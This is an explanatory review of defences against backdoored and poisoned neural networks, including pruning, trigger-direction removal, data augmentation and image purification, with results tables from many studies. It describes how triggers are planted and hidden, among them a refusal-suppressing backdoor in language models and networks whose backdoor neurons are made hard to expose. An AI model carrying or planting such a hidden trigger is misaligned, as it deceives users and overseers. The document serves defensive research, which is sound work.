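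Pruning typically goes through three phases. It first deletes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which affects neither clean accuracy nor attack success. It then deletes neurons that only the trigger activates, so attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it deletes neurons that clean inputs use, and clean accuracy drops. This drop is the defender's only signal to stop, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success.

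Fine-tuning alone should leave idle neurons unchanged. If a neuron's total is well below zero on every clean image, its output stays at zero after a small change to its incoming weights. The loss doesn't change, so the gradient for those weights is zero. The gradient for the neuron's outgoing weights is also zero, because they multiply an output of zero. Training on clean data should therefore not break the link between the trigger and the target class.

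Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors. In a network trained on pictures of 1,283 people, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify the wearer as one chosen person. In speech recognition, a noise pattern made the network report the next digit up, such as 4 for a spoken "three". In traffic sign recognition, a sticky note on a sign made the network confuse stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The pruning-only column shows results for pruning that stopped once accuracy had fallen by about 4%.

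| Task | Attack success, no defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% | 84.9% → 87.3% |

The combination did better than either part alone on speech and traffic signs, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The remaining 29% on traffic signs is the relative drop in accuracy caused by the note. It implies that the repaired network correctly classified about 62% of signs with a note, compared with 87% of ordinary signs.

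Fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor, which does not fit the explanation of why fine-tuning fails. Perhaps some of the backdoor's neurons had low average activation but still fired on some clean images, so fine-tuning updated them to some extent.

### When backdoor and ordinary behaviour share neurons

Liu and colleagues also tested networks that violated their premise, because clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning alone mostly failed. The face backdoor survived until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. For speech, reducing attack success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. For traffic signs, attack success stayed high even as accuracy fell. Fine-pruning still worked, reducing attack success to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs.

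Poisoning therefore often produces idle neurons, but a backdoor can work without them. A neuron's output can take a range of values, so a trigger can act by changing how strongly the neuron fires. It could also suppress neurons that clean inputs activate.

According to Liu and colleagues, fine-pruning works in this test because shared neurons are active on clean data, so fine-tuning can change them. Pruning handles backdoors in idle neurons, and fine-tuning handles those in shared ones. But after fine-tuning alone, the speech backdoor still succeeded 52% of the time in this test, compared with 0% after fine-pruning, so pruning must have contributed too, perhaps by removing some of the shared neurons before accuracy reached the limit.

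Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a shared backdoor. The clean data does not penalise the trigger's effect, so training can settle on weights that fit that data and keep the backdoor. Liu and colleagues point out that adding enough random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would erase any backdoor, but in the extreme this amounts to training from scratch, which the defender wanted to avoid.

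A backdoor can also share neurons with the network's normal task when the attacker has not tried to evade pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. It pruned the least active neurons in one layer until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. Attack success did not change in three of the tests, and the largest average drop was 28 points, with a standard error of 27. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with the same neurons that it used for clean examples. The experiment left out fine-tuning, so it tests the premise of fine-pruning rather than the full defence.

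### Other marks of a backdoor neuron

Even when a backdoor does occupy idle neurons, pruning by idleness is imprecise. In the original tests, Liu and colleagues had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before the backdoor failed, and most of those neurons presumably had nothing to do with the trigger. Later methods use more specific signs to identify backdoor neurons.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that cause errors when the defender slightly changes their weights. They scale each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ between −ε and ε to maximise the loss on clean images. With the same ε, backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones. Most of the images they misclassified were assigned to the attacker's target class, even though none contained the trigger.

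For example, a neuron might have a weighted sum of 1.0 on a clean image and a bias of −1.2. The total is −0.2, so the neuron does not fire. With ε = 0.4, the weighted sum can rise to 1.4 and the bias can shrink to −0.72. The total becomes 0.68, and the neuron, which was meant to respond to the trigger, now fires on the clean image.

The method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. With L as the loss on clean images, it solves

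min over m of [α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)]

The first term keeps the pruned network accurate, and the second keeps it stable under the worst small changes. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and deleted every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2. Their network has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the defender has few masks to fit and 500 clean images can be enough.

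Sensitivity is an imperfect sign that a neuron carries a backdoor, because clean networks also contain some sensitive neurons, and a stronger search makes more of them look suspicious. Against the Blend attack with ε = 0.4, pruning after one search step removed 233 neurons and left an attack success rate of 0.5%. Pruning after ten steps removed 296 neurons but left a rate of 31%, because the method could no longer tell the backdoor's neurons from the others.

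Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use the weights alone. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so some channels should react unusually strongly to small changes in their input. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Zheng and colleagues approximate it for channel k by

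σ(W_k) = max over z ≠ 0 of ‖W_k z‖ / ‖z‖

where W_k holds the channel's weights, rearranged as a matrix. The earlier layers also amplify changes, but they do so equally for all channels in a layer and drop out of the comparison. The defender deletes every channel whose score exceeds μ + u · s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer. On CIFAR-10, u was 3.

In any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean. With u = 3, the rule can therefore delete at most a tenth of a layer's channels. This limit protects accuracy, but the method relies on the backdoor occupying only a few channels per layer.

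The method needs no clean images and took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. But the best value of u for one type of network, about 9, did not work for others, and a defender with no data cannot test the chosen value. A more basic objection, raised in the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), is that most filters in Zheng and colleagues' own measurements reacted to the trigger to some extent and did not fall into two separate groups.

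The survey also describes a method that uses the average and spread of each channel's values, which many networks store during training. If some training images carried a trigger, these stored figures will differ from those the defender measures on clean images. The method deletes the channels with the largest differences.

Reconstructive neuron pruning comes from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, a group that overlaps with the one behind anti-backdoor learning. It damages the network's ordinary abilities in order to expose the backdoor:

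1. Train the network to raise its loss on clean images until its accuracy is no better than chance. Neurons that serve only the backdoor barely change, and the network now tends to give the target class for every image.
2. Freeze these damaged weights and give each filter a mask between 0 and 1. Adjust only the masks to lower the loss on the same images.
3. Return to the original network and delete the filters whose masks have fallen close to zero.

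The masks in step 2 can only weaken filters, and weakening those that push clean images towards the target class is a direct way to reduce the errors. Li and colleagues instead describe the network as reusing its backdoor neurons to make up for the lost features. They found that the two steps must work differently, because adjusting individual weights in both reverses the damage. Dunnett and colleagues note that Li and colleagues did not check across a wide range of settings whether the damaged network favours the target class.

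The table gives the average results that each paper reports for its own method on CIFAR-10, before and after pruning.

| Method | Mark of a backdoor neuron | Clean images | Attacks | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Small changes to the neuron cause errors | 500 | 6 | 97.6% → 1.2% | 94.0% → 92.5% |
| Lipschitz | Strong reaction to small input changes | None | 7 | 98.7% → 2.8% | 94.0% → 93.4% |
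| Reconstructive | Not needed to recover ordinary abilities | 500 | 12 | 96.3% → 5.0% | 93.5% → 92.2% |

Adversarial pruning left attack success below 1% for five of the six attacks tested and at 4% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Zheng and colleagues also found that a clean-label attack had the narrowest range of thresholds that removed the backdoor without harming accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, Lipschitz pruning reduced average attack success from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%.

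A simple backdoor may need very few neurons. Reconstructive pruning removed the BadNets backdoor by deleting 41 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Across the 12 attacks it deleted between 28 and 155, with the most deleted for a clean-label attack that makes the representations of poisoned and clean images collide. That attack still succeeded 75% of the time after adversarial pruning, compared with 2% after reconstructive pruning. Li and colleagues suspect that the overlap with clean features kept the sensitivity test from detecting the backdoor's neurons.

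The tests also included two networks whose backdoor neurons were deliberately made hard to expose. Attacks on these networks still succeeded 13% and 18% of the time after reconstructive pruning, the newer method, compared with 25% and 54% after adversarial pruning.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) proposes looking for abnormally strong paths through several layers instead of single neurons. It demonstrates the method on network intrusion detection software, removing the backdoor without retraining, but leaves stronger experimental evidence and comparisons with other methods for future work.

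### Repair without pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a network and leaves the remaining weights alone. Other repairs keep every neuron and change the weights.

Plain fine-tuning continues training on clean data, and how well it works depends on how far the weights move. In Wu and Wang's tests, it lowered average attack success by 85 percentage points and accuracy by 3.5 points. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, increased these drops to 95 and 7 points. The larger updates removed more of the backdoor but also damaged features that training on 500 images could not restore. FT-SAM, a refinement in the 2024 survey, trains the network to stay accurate under the most damaging small changes to its weights. This is meant to move the weights away from their backdoored values, which ordinary fine-tuning barely changes.

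Distillation trains one network to imitate another. In neural attention distillation, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean data. The original then trains on clean data while learning to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in an image the network responds most. Zheng and colleagues found that this cut average attack success to 4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 62% on Tiny-ImageNet.

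Unlearning trains the network to give the right answer when the trigger is present. Anti-backdoor learning can do this with suspected poison from the training set. A defender working after training has no poisoned images and must construct substitutes. Typically the defender searches for changes that make the network misclassify clean images, then trains it on the changed images with the correct labels. If the search does not find something close to the real trigger, the backdoor may survive. Reconstructive pruning also has a step called unlearning, but there the network unlearns its ordinary task, and the defender uses the damaged weights only to decide what to delete.

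Fine-pruning combines pruning with plain fine-tuning. The 2024 survey also describes two methods that limit neurons instead of deleting them. One caps the activation of each channel, on the theory that triggers cause unusually large activations. The other inserts an extra layer that scales down suspicious channels and leaves all the original weights in place.

### Tests by other researchers

The three papers that introduced the successors all used fine-pruning as a baseline, with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and the same type of network, but their results for it differ widely. Against Blend, fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 65% in Wu and Wang's tests, 3% in Zheng and colleagues' and 68% in Li and colleagues'. Against one kind of clean-label attack, the rates were 3%, 93% and 24%, respectively. Differences this large make it risky to rank methods by the results in their own papers.

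Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen repair methods in 122,236 experiments and found that most newer ones did not substantially improve on two early ones. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested pruning methods on eight attacks, four types of network, three datasets and three poisoning rates. With 100 clean images per class, median attack success was 12% after fine-pruning, 17% after adversarial pruning and 81% after reconstructive pruning.

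The result for reconstructive pruning is far from the 5% in the original paper, but two weaknesses that Li and colleagues had identified may explain much of the gap. Their method has trouble when the poisoning rate is 1% or less, because the backdoor's neurons are then harder to distinguish, and it fails on compact networks such as EfficientNet. In the follow-up, two of the four network types are compact and one of the three poisoning rates is 1%, so about two thirds of the settings have at least one of these problems.

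The follow-up also proposes a pruning method that does not require every neuron to belong to either the backdoor or the ordinary task. It learns which neurons both need and protects them. For the rest, it learns a mask and an inverse mask, each of which keeps what the other deletes. The network should work normally with the mask, while the inverse should keep the backdoor and lose the ordinary abilities. The defender then

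1. searches for changes to clean images that fool both the full network and the one with the inverse mask, as substitutes for the unknown trigger,
2. adjusts the masks so that the network with the normal mask classifies the changed images correctly,
3. repeats both steps and finally applies the normal mask.

With 100 clean images per class, this pruning method reduced median attack success to 4%, lower than the other pruning methods achieved but slightly higher than FT-SAM's 3%. It also reduced accuracy more than FT-SAM did. Blend and another image-wide attack remained difficult to defend against.

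### Backdoors in image transformers

Much of the evidence for pruning comes from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and represents each as a vector, or list of numbers. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds to them. A feature can be a direction in the vector space, spread over many of the numbers, and need not match any single neuron.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether backdoors take this form. They gave the same images to a backdoored transformer with and without the trigger and averaged the difference between the activations. This gave a direction r̂, scaled to length 1. They then removed the direction from every set of weights W that writes to the vector:

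W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

After this change, the weights can no longer add anything along r̂. Across 33 backdoored models, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Robust accuracy rose from 2% to 65%. The defence clearly failed only against the Blend attack on CIFAR-100.

Such a backdoor is hard to prune. Suppose, for example, that the vector has 100 numbers and the trigger changes all of them equally. Deleting five numbers removes only 5% of the trigger's squared length, along with whatever information those numbers held about ordinary features. Removing the direction of the trigger's change eliminates the trigger's whole signal and only one of the 100 dimensions. However, Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to find that direction, so they present the method as a way to study backdoors, not as a defence.

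Other tests on image transformers also suggest that backdoors and ordinary abilities overlap. In *PASTA* (2026), adversarial neuron pruning lowered both clean accuracy and attack success. *BadPatches* (2025) studied transformers that send parts of an image to different specialised subnetworks. Pruning their less active neurons did not remove the backdoor, which the paper attributes to neurons that carry both backdoor and normal features.

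Pruning works on some transformers. Dunnett and colleagues applied their invertible masks to the individual numbers of the vector in models trained on traffic signs. With 100 clean images per class, median attack success was 5% for BadNets and close to zero for an attack that subtly reduces the range of colours, but still 67% for an attack that creates a different trigger for each image. Results for language models were also mixed. In *ToxScreen* (2026), pruning weakened a refusal-suppressing backdoor faster than it weakened general ability, but a backdoor that changed sentiment was at least as widely spread as general ability.

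## Mixing and cutting images as a defence

Strong data augmentation, unlike pruning, does not require the defender to find the neurons that carry a backdoor. The defender randomly alters every training image, clean or poisoned, on the assumption that this damages the poison more than the ordinary content. Developers already use these methods to make networks more accurate, so using them as a defence might not reduce accuracy.

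### Four ways to alter an image

In the formulas below, x is an image and y is its label, written as a list of class probabilities. M is a grid with 0 for every pixel inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 for every other pixel, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

- Mixup blends two images like a double exposure: x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with the label ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.
- Cutout blacks out the rectangle and keeps the label: x̃ = M ⊙ x.
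- CutMix fills the rectangle with the same part of another image: x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂, with the label ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.
- MaxUp makes several altered copies x̃ⱼ of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, so it minimises the average of maxⱼ ℓ(θ; x̃ⱼ, y).

Mixup and CutMix draw a new λ between 0 and 1 for each pair. In CutMix, the sides of the rectangle are √(1 − λ) times those of the image. If λ is 0.75, a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image gets a 16 × 16 rectangle, a quarter of its area. If the rectangle contains part of a frog and the rest of the image shows a bird, the label is "75% bird, 25% frog". The loss is −0.75 ln p_bird − 0.25 ln p_frog, which is lowest when the network predicts exactly those shares.

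The defender also has to trust the augmentation code. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious augmentation routine can plant a backdoor even when the original dataset is clean.

### Why this might disrupt poison

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) argues that poisoning "gerrymanders" the network's decision boundary. In a targeted attack, the network learns to misclassify a small, irregular region around the target image while still classifying the surrounding images correctly. Mixup trains the network to change its prediction gradually along the line between any two training images. A small region with a different label on such a line would raise the loss, so training should smooth it away.

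The extended version of the study, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), adds the hypothesis that mixing dilutes the poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a poisoned image is nearly always mixed with clean ones. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, an equal blend with one clean image reduces the maximum change to 8, and an equal blend with three reduces it to 4.

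Mixup can preserve the link between a visible patch and a label. Suppose every training image of a bird carries the patch and no other image does. A blend of 70% patched bird and 30% frog then shows the patch at 70% strength and has a label that is 70% "bird", so the network can still get the "bird" part of the label right from the patch alone.

CutMix breaks the link between the patch and the label "bird". The pasted rectangle may cover the patch, leaving an image with no patch and a label that is mostly "bird". The rectangle may also carry the whole patch onto a frog image, whose label stays mostly "frog". In both cases the network needs the animal's features, such as feathers and beaks, to predict the label.

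### Tests on patches

Borgnia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They created a clean-label backdoor by putting 4 × 4 patches on images of one target class without changing the labels. In one setting they patched all 5,000 images of the class, and in the other they patched 500, as in the earlier bird example. They measured attack success on patched test images from another class.

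The original study averaged over four runs, and *DP-InstaHide* repeated the tests with 20.

| Target-class images patched | Training | Attack success, 4 runs | Clean accuracy, 4 runs | Attack success, 20 runs | Clean accuracy, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 100% | 85% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| 100% | Mixup | 100% | 85% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| 100% | CutMix | 36% | 94% | 14.1% | 94.2% |
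| 10% | Ordinary | 57% | 94% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| 10% | Mixup | 42% | 95% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| 10% | CutMix | 23% | 95% | 7.0% | 95.1% |

The results fit the explanation. Mixup didn't help when every bird image had a patch, but it did when most had none, because the network then had to learn real features as well. CutMix helped in both settings. In the larger test, the methods ranked in the same order but CutMix gave much stronger protection, so the exact figures from the first four runs are unreliable.

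In the 10% setting, attack success was 48% after filtering with spectral signatures and 44% after filtering with Activation Clustering, about the same as without a defence. Both filters also lowered accuracy.

### Tests on a targeted attack

Borgnia and colleagues' second experiment used Witches' Brew, a gradient-matching attack of the kind EPIC was designed to stop. The attacker altered 1% of the training images by up to 16 steps per pixel. Each of the 20 runs used a new target image and a new wrong label. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same defence as the victim's.

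| Training | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Noisy gradients, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Noisy gradients, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Mixup halved the success of the basic attack, but most of this protection disappeared when the attacker anticipated it. Mixing four images lost even more of its effect, with attack success rising from 5% to 55%, while MaxUp held up best.

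Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse against CutMix than the basic one. Borgnia and colleagues suggest this is because an attacker who knows about CutMix still cannot predict where the rectangle will fall. But an attacker could use the basic attack, which succeeded 75% of the time, so the 60% figure for the adaptive attack overstates the protection.

These differences are also uncertain. With 20 runs and one target image per run, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points. Some of the adaptive figures may come from fewer runs. *DP-InstaHide* reports 72.73% for mixup and 81.25% for cutout, which match 8 out of 11 and 13 out of 16 but are not possible with 20 single-target runs.

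Augmentation compares well with clipping gradients and adding noise to them. At about 91.5% accuracy, the basic attack succeeded 45% of the time against mixup and 77% of the time against weak gradient noise. Stronger noise nearly eliminated the basic attack but lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. MaxUp lowered accuracy by 6 points and protected better against the adaptive attack than the stronger noise did.

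### Was there no accuracy tradeoff?

The title of the 2020 study claims protection without a loss of accuracy, and its abstract highlights a nine-point gain from CutMix. That gain comes from the setting in which every target-class image carried the patch. Ordinary training reached only 85% there because the network had learned the patch instead of the class. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so getting one entirely wrong would lower a network's accuracy from 94% to about 85%. CutMix recovered the lost accuracy. With 10% of the class patched, ordinary training already reached 94%, and CutMix added only one point.

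Against the targeted attack, the mild methods lowered accuracy by about half a point and left attack success at 45% or more. The two variants that reduced attack success to 5% lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 points. The title's claim is therefore roughly right for the mild methods but wrong for the strongest protection. *DP-InstaHide* reports "only a small accuracy trade-off" in its abstract.

Mild mixing can improve accuracy when no attack is present. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Accuracy was 91.5% with ordinary crops and flips, 93.5% with added CutMix and 93.9% with added mixup. The targeted-attack tests used only 40 epochs, which may be too few for the harder mixed images to improve accuracy.

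### Adding noise

*DP-InstaHide* combines mixup with random noise to obtain a formal privacy guarantee. It averages k images with equal weights and adds Laplacian noise of scale σ to every pixel. The guarantee limits how much one original image can change the probability of any resulting dataset:

1. With n original images, a given image enters any one mixture with probability k/n.
2. If the images differ by at most 1 in total, summed over all pixels, swapping one image shifts the mixture by at most 1/k.
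3. With the noise, such a shift changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^(1/(kσ)).
4. If the image is absent from the mixture, nothing changes. Averaging over both cases and adding up over T mixtures gives

ε = T · ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(kσ))) ≤ T/(kσ)

The bound on the right is inversely proportional to k, and the paper concludes that mixing k images makes the guarantee at least k times stronger. The exact formula gives a smaller improvement. For 50,000 mixtures of 50,000 images with σ = 1, ε is 1.7 without mixing and 1.1 with mixtures of four, which makes the guarantee about 1.5 times stronger. The improvement is less than fourfold because each image, although it has a quarter of the weight in a mixture, appears in four times as many mixtures.

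With weak noise the improvement approaches a factor of four, but the guarantee is then meaningless. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if each ranges from 0 to 1, two images can differ by up to 3,072 in total, not 1. With mixtures of four images and noise of 16/255, one of the levels in the experiments, the limit on ε is about 600 million. Even if no two images differed by more than 100, the limit would be about 20 million.

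In the experiments, adding noise of 16/255 to MaxUp cut the adaptive attack's success rate to zero, from 20% with MaxUp alone. According to the paper, such defences usually do better in practice than the theory can guarantee.

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, fit noise to each image instead of mixing images. They found that effective poisoned images create small regions where the training loss rises sharply, which supports the idea of an irregular pocket. Their method trains a network for five epochs and then looks for the largest noise r that barely changes its prediction, by minimising

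D(f(x + r), f(x)) − c · ‖r‖

where D measures the difference between two predictions and c rewards larger noise. The defender adds this fixed noise to the image, along with a little fresh random noise each time the image is used.

Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced attack success from 75% to 0–5% and accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5–91.9%. The fitted noise may not have contributed much, because uniform random noise alone, at twice the strength, also reduced attack success to 0%, with 91.6% accuracy. Two other kinds of random noise lowered accuracy by about two points more.

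The method was weaker when the defender retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Attacks that had always succeeded still worked 30% to 35% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

### Other triggers and datasets

*DP-InstaHide* also tested mixup and CutMix against four other attacks, with 20 trials each. The table shows attack success.

| Attack | No defence | Mixup | CutMix | Spectral signatures | Activation Clustering |
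|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 80% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 45% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% | 60% | 45% |

Poison Frogs is a collision attack, like the earlier example with the dogs and the fish, while Convex Polytope surrounds the target's representation with poisoned ones. Mixing images easily disrupts an exact collision but is less effective against a surrounded target. In ten trials on ImageNet, mixup reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 50%, and mixing four images reduced it to 30%.

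Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, describe these methods as special cases of a broader defence, which creates new poison in every training batch and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. The defence amounts to mixup if the poison is a faint copy of one image laid over another, CutMix if it is a pasted piece of another image, and cutout if the pasted piece is plain grey.

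They tested two 4 × 4 triggers, a noisy checkerboard and a small Firefox logo, on 5% of CIFAR-10's training images. Training with random noise patches reduced the checkerboard's success rate from 70% to 30%, but the logo's only from 80% to 66%. CutMix reduced both to about 26%, and accuracy was about half a point lower than with ordinary training. Training with pieces of real images evidently protects against a wider range of triggers than training with noise does. The result doesn't independently replicate the 2020 study, because four of the paper's authors worked on both.

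The framework's full defence against gradient matching reduced attack success from 90% to 0%. It lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours.

Mixup did poorly against Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger attack used to test EPIC. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), the paper that introduced the attack, reports that mixup reduced attack success from 85% to 70%, with standard errors of 6 and 11 points, so the improvement may be chance. Accuracy fell by about one point, to 91.3%. Filtering with spectral signatures worked better, reducing attack success to 37%.

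Results were also mixed for networks that already contained a backdoor. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), mixup reduced the success rate of the BadNets patch from 100% to 68%, and cutout reduced it to 28%. Against the Trojan trigger, the success rate was still 96% after mixup, which also lowered accuracy by more than nine points, and 50% after cutout. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when the altered images resemble the trigger. Cutout's black square looks somewhat like a small patch, unlike mixup's blend of two photographs.

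*Perturb and Recover* (2024) provides further evidence from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Two existing methods for removing backdoors from CLIP rely on augmentation. They had worked against triggers made of random noise but failed against stripes, triangles and text, which have little in common with the alterations those methods use.

Mixup may also help recover accuracy lost to another defence. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) studies training on both labelled and unlabelled images. Blurring the images and changing the loss reduced attack success from 90% to 1%, but also made the model less accurate on clean data. The paper adds mixup to improve accuracy without strengthening the attack, arguing that mixing spreads the trigger across all classes and so weakens its link to any one of them.

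### Data made unlearnable on purpose

Some owners of photographs poison their own data by adding a faint perturbation to every image before publishing it, so that anyone who trains on the images without permission gets a poor model. Researchers call such data unlearnable. The labels are correct and the poisoning rate is 100%, so this is indiscriminate clean-label poisoning, and the person training the model is the defender.

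Liu, Chen and Zhang tested several kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 data, including their own, which they designed with a linear model. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, with the last column giving results for models trained on heavily compressed JPEG images.

| Perturbation | Crops and flips | Mixup | CutMix | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 88.8% | 83.9% |
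| Error-minimising | 24.8% | 48.3% | 29.4% | 89.2% | 80.9% |
| Neural tangent | 30.2% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 70.6% | 74.6% |
| Self-ensemble | 8.9% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 9.6% | 82.4% |
| Autoregressive | 17.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 38.4% | 83.4% |
| Linear | 12.9% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 17.0% | 76.7% |

Mixing mostly failed and sometimes made the result worse. It cannot dilute the poison here, because every image it blends in is also poisoned. Mixup may also preserve these perturbations for the same reason that it preserves a patch on every bird. If the strength of a pattern predicts the label, a blended image contains the patterns in the same proportions as the labels. Liu, Chen and Zhang found that all the perturbations they tested made networks behave more like linear models, which fits this explanation.

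Compression worked much better because it discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. It also discards useful detail, and heavy compression of clean images lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which introduced error-minimising perturbations, found that mixing and cutting partly removed perturbations fitted to each image but had far less effect on a single pattern shared by a whole class. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to raise its loss, reached 85% accuracy, about ten points below ordinary training on clean data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reviewed such conflicting findings and concluded that poisoning attacks "have unpredictable reactions to data augmentation".

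Stronger augmentation can recover most of the accuracy. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, compared three methods on six kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 data. All three began by training on whichever altered copy of each image had the highest loss, as MaxUp does. UEraser, an existing method that uses a fixed set of three strong alterations, reached 84% to 90% accuracy on all six.

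Dang and colleagues' method learns which of up to 18 alterations raise the loss most on a network that has already fitted the perturbation. After learning from error-minimising data, it reached 80% accuracy on that kind of data but only 22% on autoregressive data, where randomly chosen alterations reached 48%. The learned choice had become too specific to one perturbation. Selecting the altered copy with the highest loss was also essential, since accuracy stayed near 25% when the network trained on randomly chosen copies from the start.

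UEraser was less accurate on clean data, reaching 91.9% compared with 95.6% for the learned method. *ARMOR* (2025) shows that augmentation weakens existing unlearnable data, and presents new perturbations designed to help data owners withstand it.

### Rebuilding the images

Purification replaces every image with a close reconstruction from a generative model, in the hope that the model reproduces the visible content and loses the poison. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, pass each image through three steps:

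1. An encoder turns the image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors.
2. The method replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones.
3. A decoder rebuilds the image from the new grid.

Each of the grid's 64 entries is one of 512 options, so the grid takes 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 for the original image. Branch and colleagues argue that this is enough room for the visible content but not for the poison as well. They also report nearly lossless reconstructions, which is hard to reconcile with so little stored information. A second network learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp pictures.

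They compared the method with friendly noise, JPEG compression and PureGen, an earlier purifier that refines each image in hundreds of small steps. All three attacks used correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 1%. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44%, 94.8% | 44%, 94.9% | 46%, 89.8% |
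| Friendly noise | 0%, 91.2% | 8%, 91.0% | 8%, 87.8% |
| JPEG | 0%, 90.0% | 2%, 92.9% | 0%, 90.4% |
| PureGen (diffusion) | 0%, 90.9% | 2%, 91.0% | 0%, 91.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0%, 92.8% | 2%, 94.6% | 0%, 91.4% |

PureVQ-GAN gave the best balance overall and needed no clean images, because its purifier was trained on the same poisoned data as the classifier. JPEG compression stopped the attacks almost as well, with accuracy only one to three points lower. The purifier used for the main results has 300 million parameters, far more than the classifier it protects. The tests did not include an attacker who anticipated the purification.

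In *ECLIPSE*, Wang (2024) says that earlier diffusion-based defences against indiscriminate clean-label poison needed many clean images, and proposes one that needs only a few. Diffusion models add noise to an image and then remove it step by step. Some poisons survive the noise better than others, so the method includes an extra step to remove what is left. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports that a short sequence of fixed image transformations performed about as well as AVATAR, a diffusion purifier, on most unlearnable datasets and recovered much more accuracy on autoregressive data.

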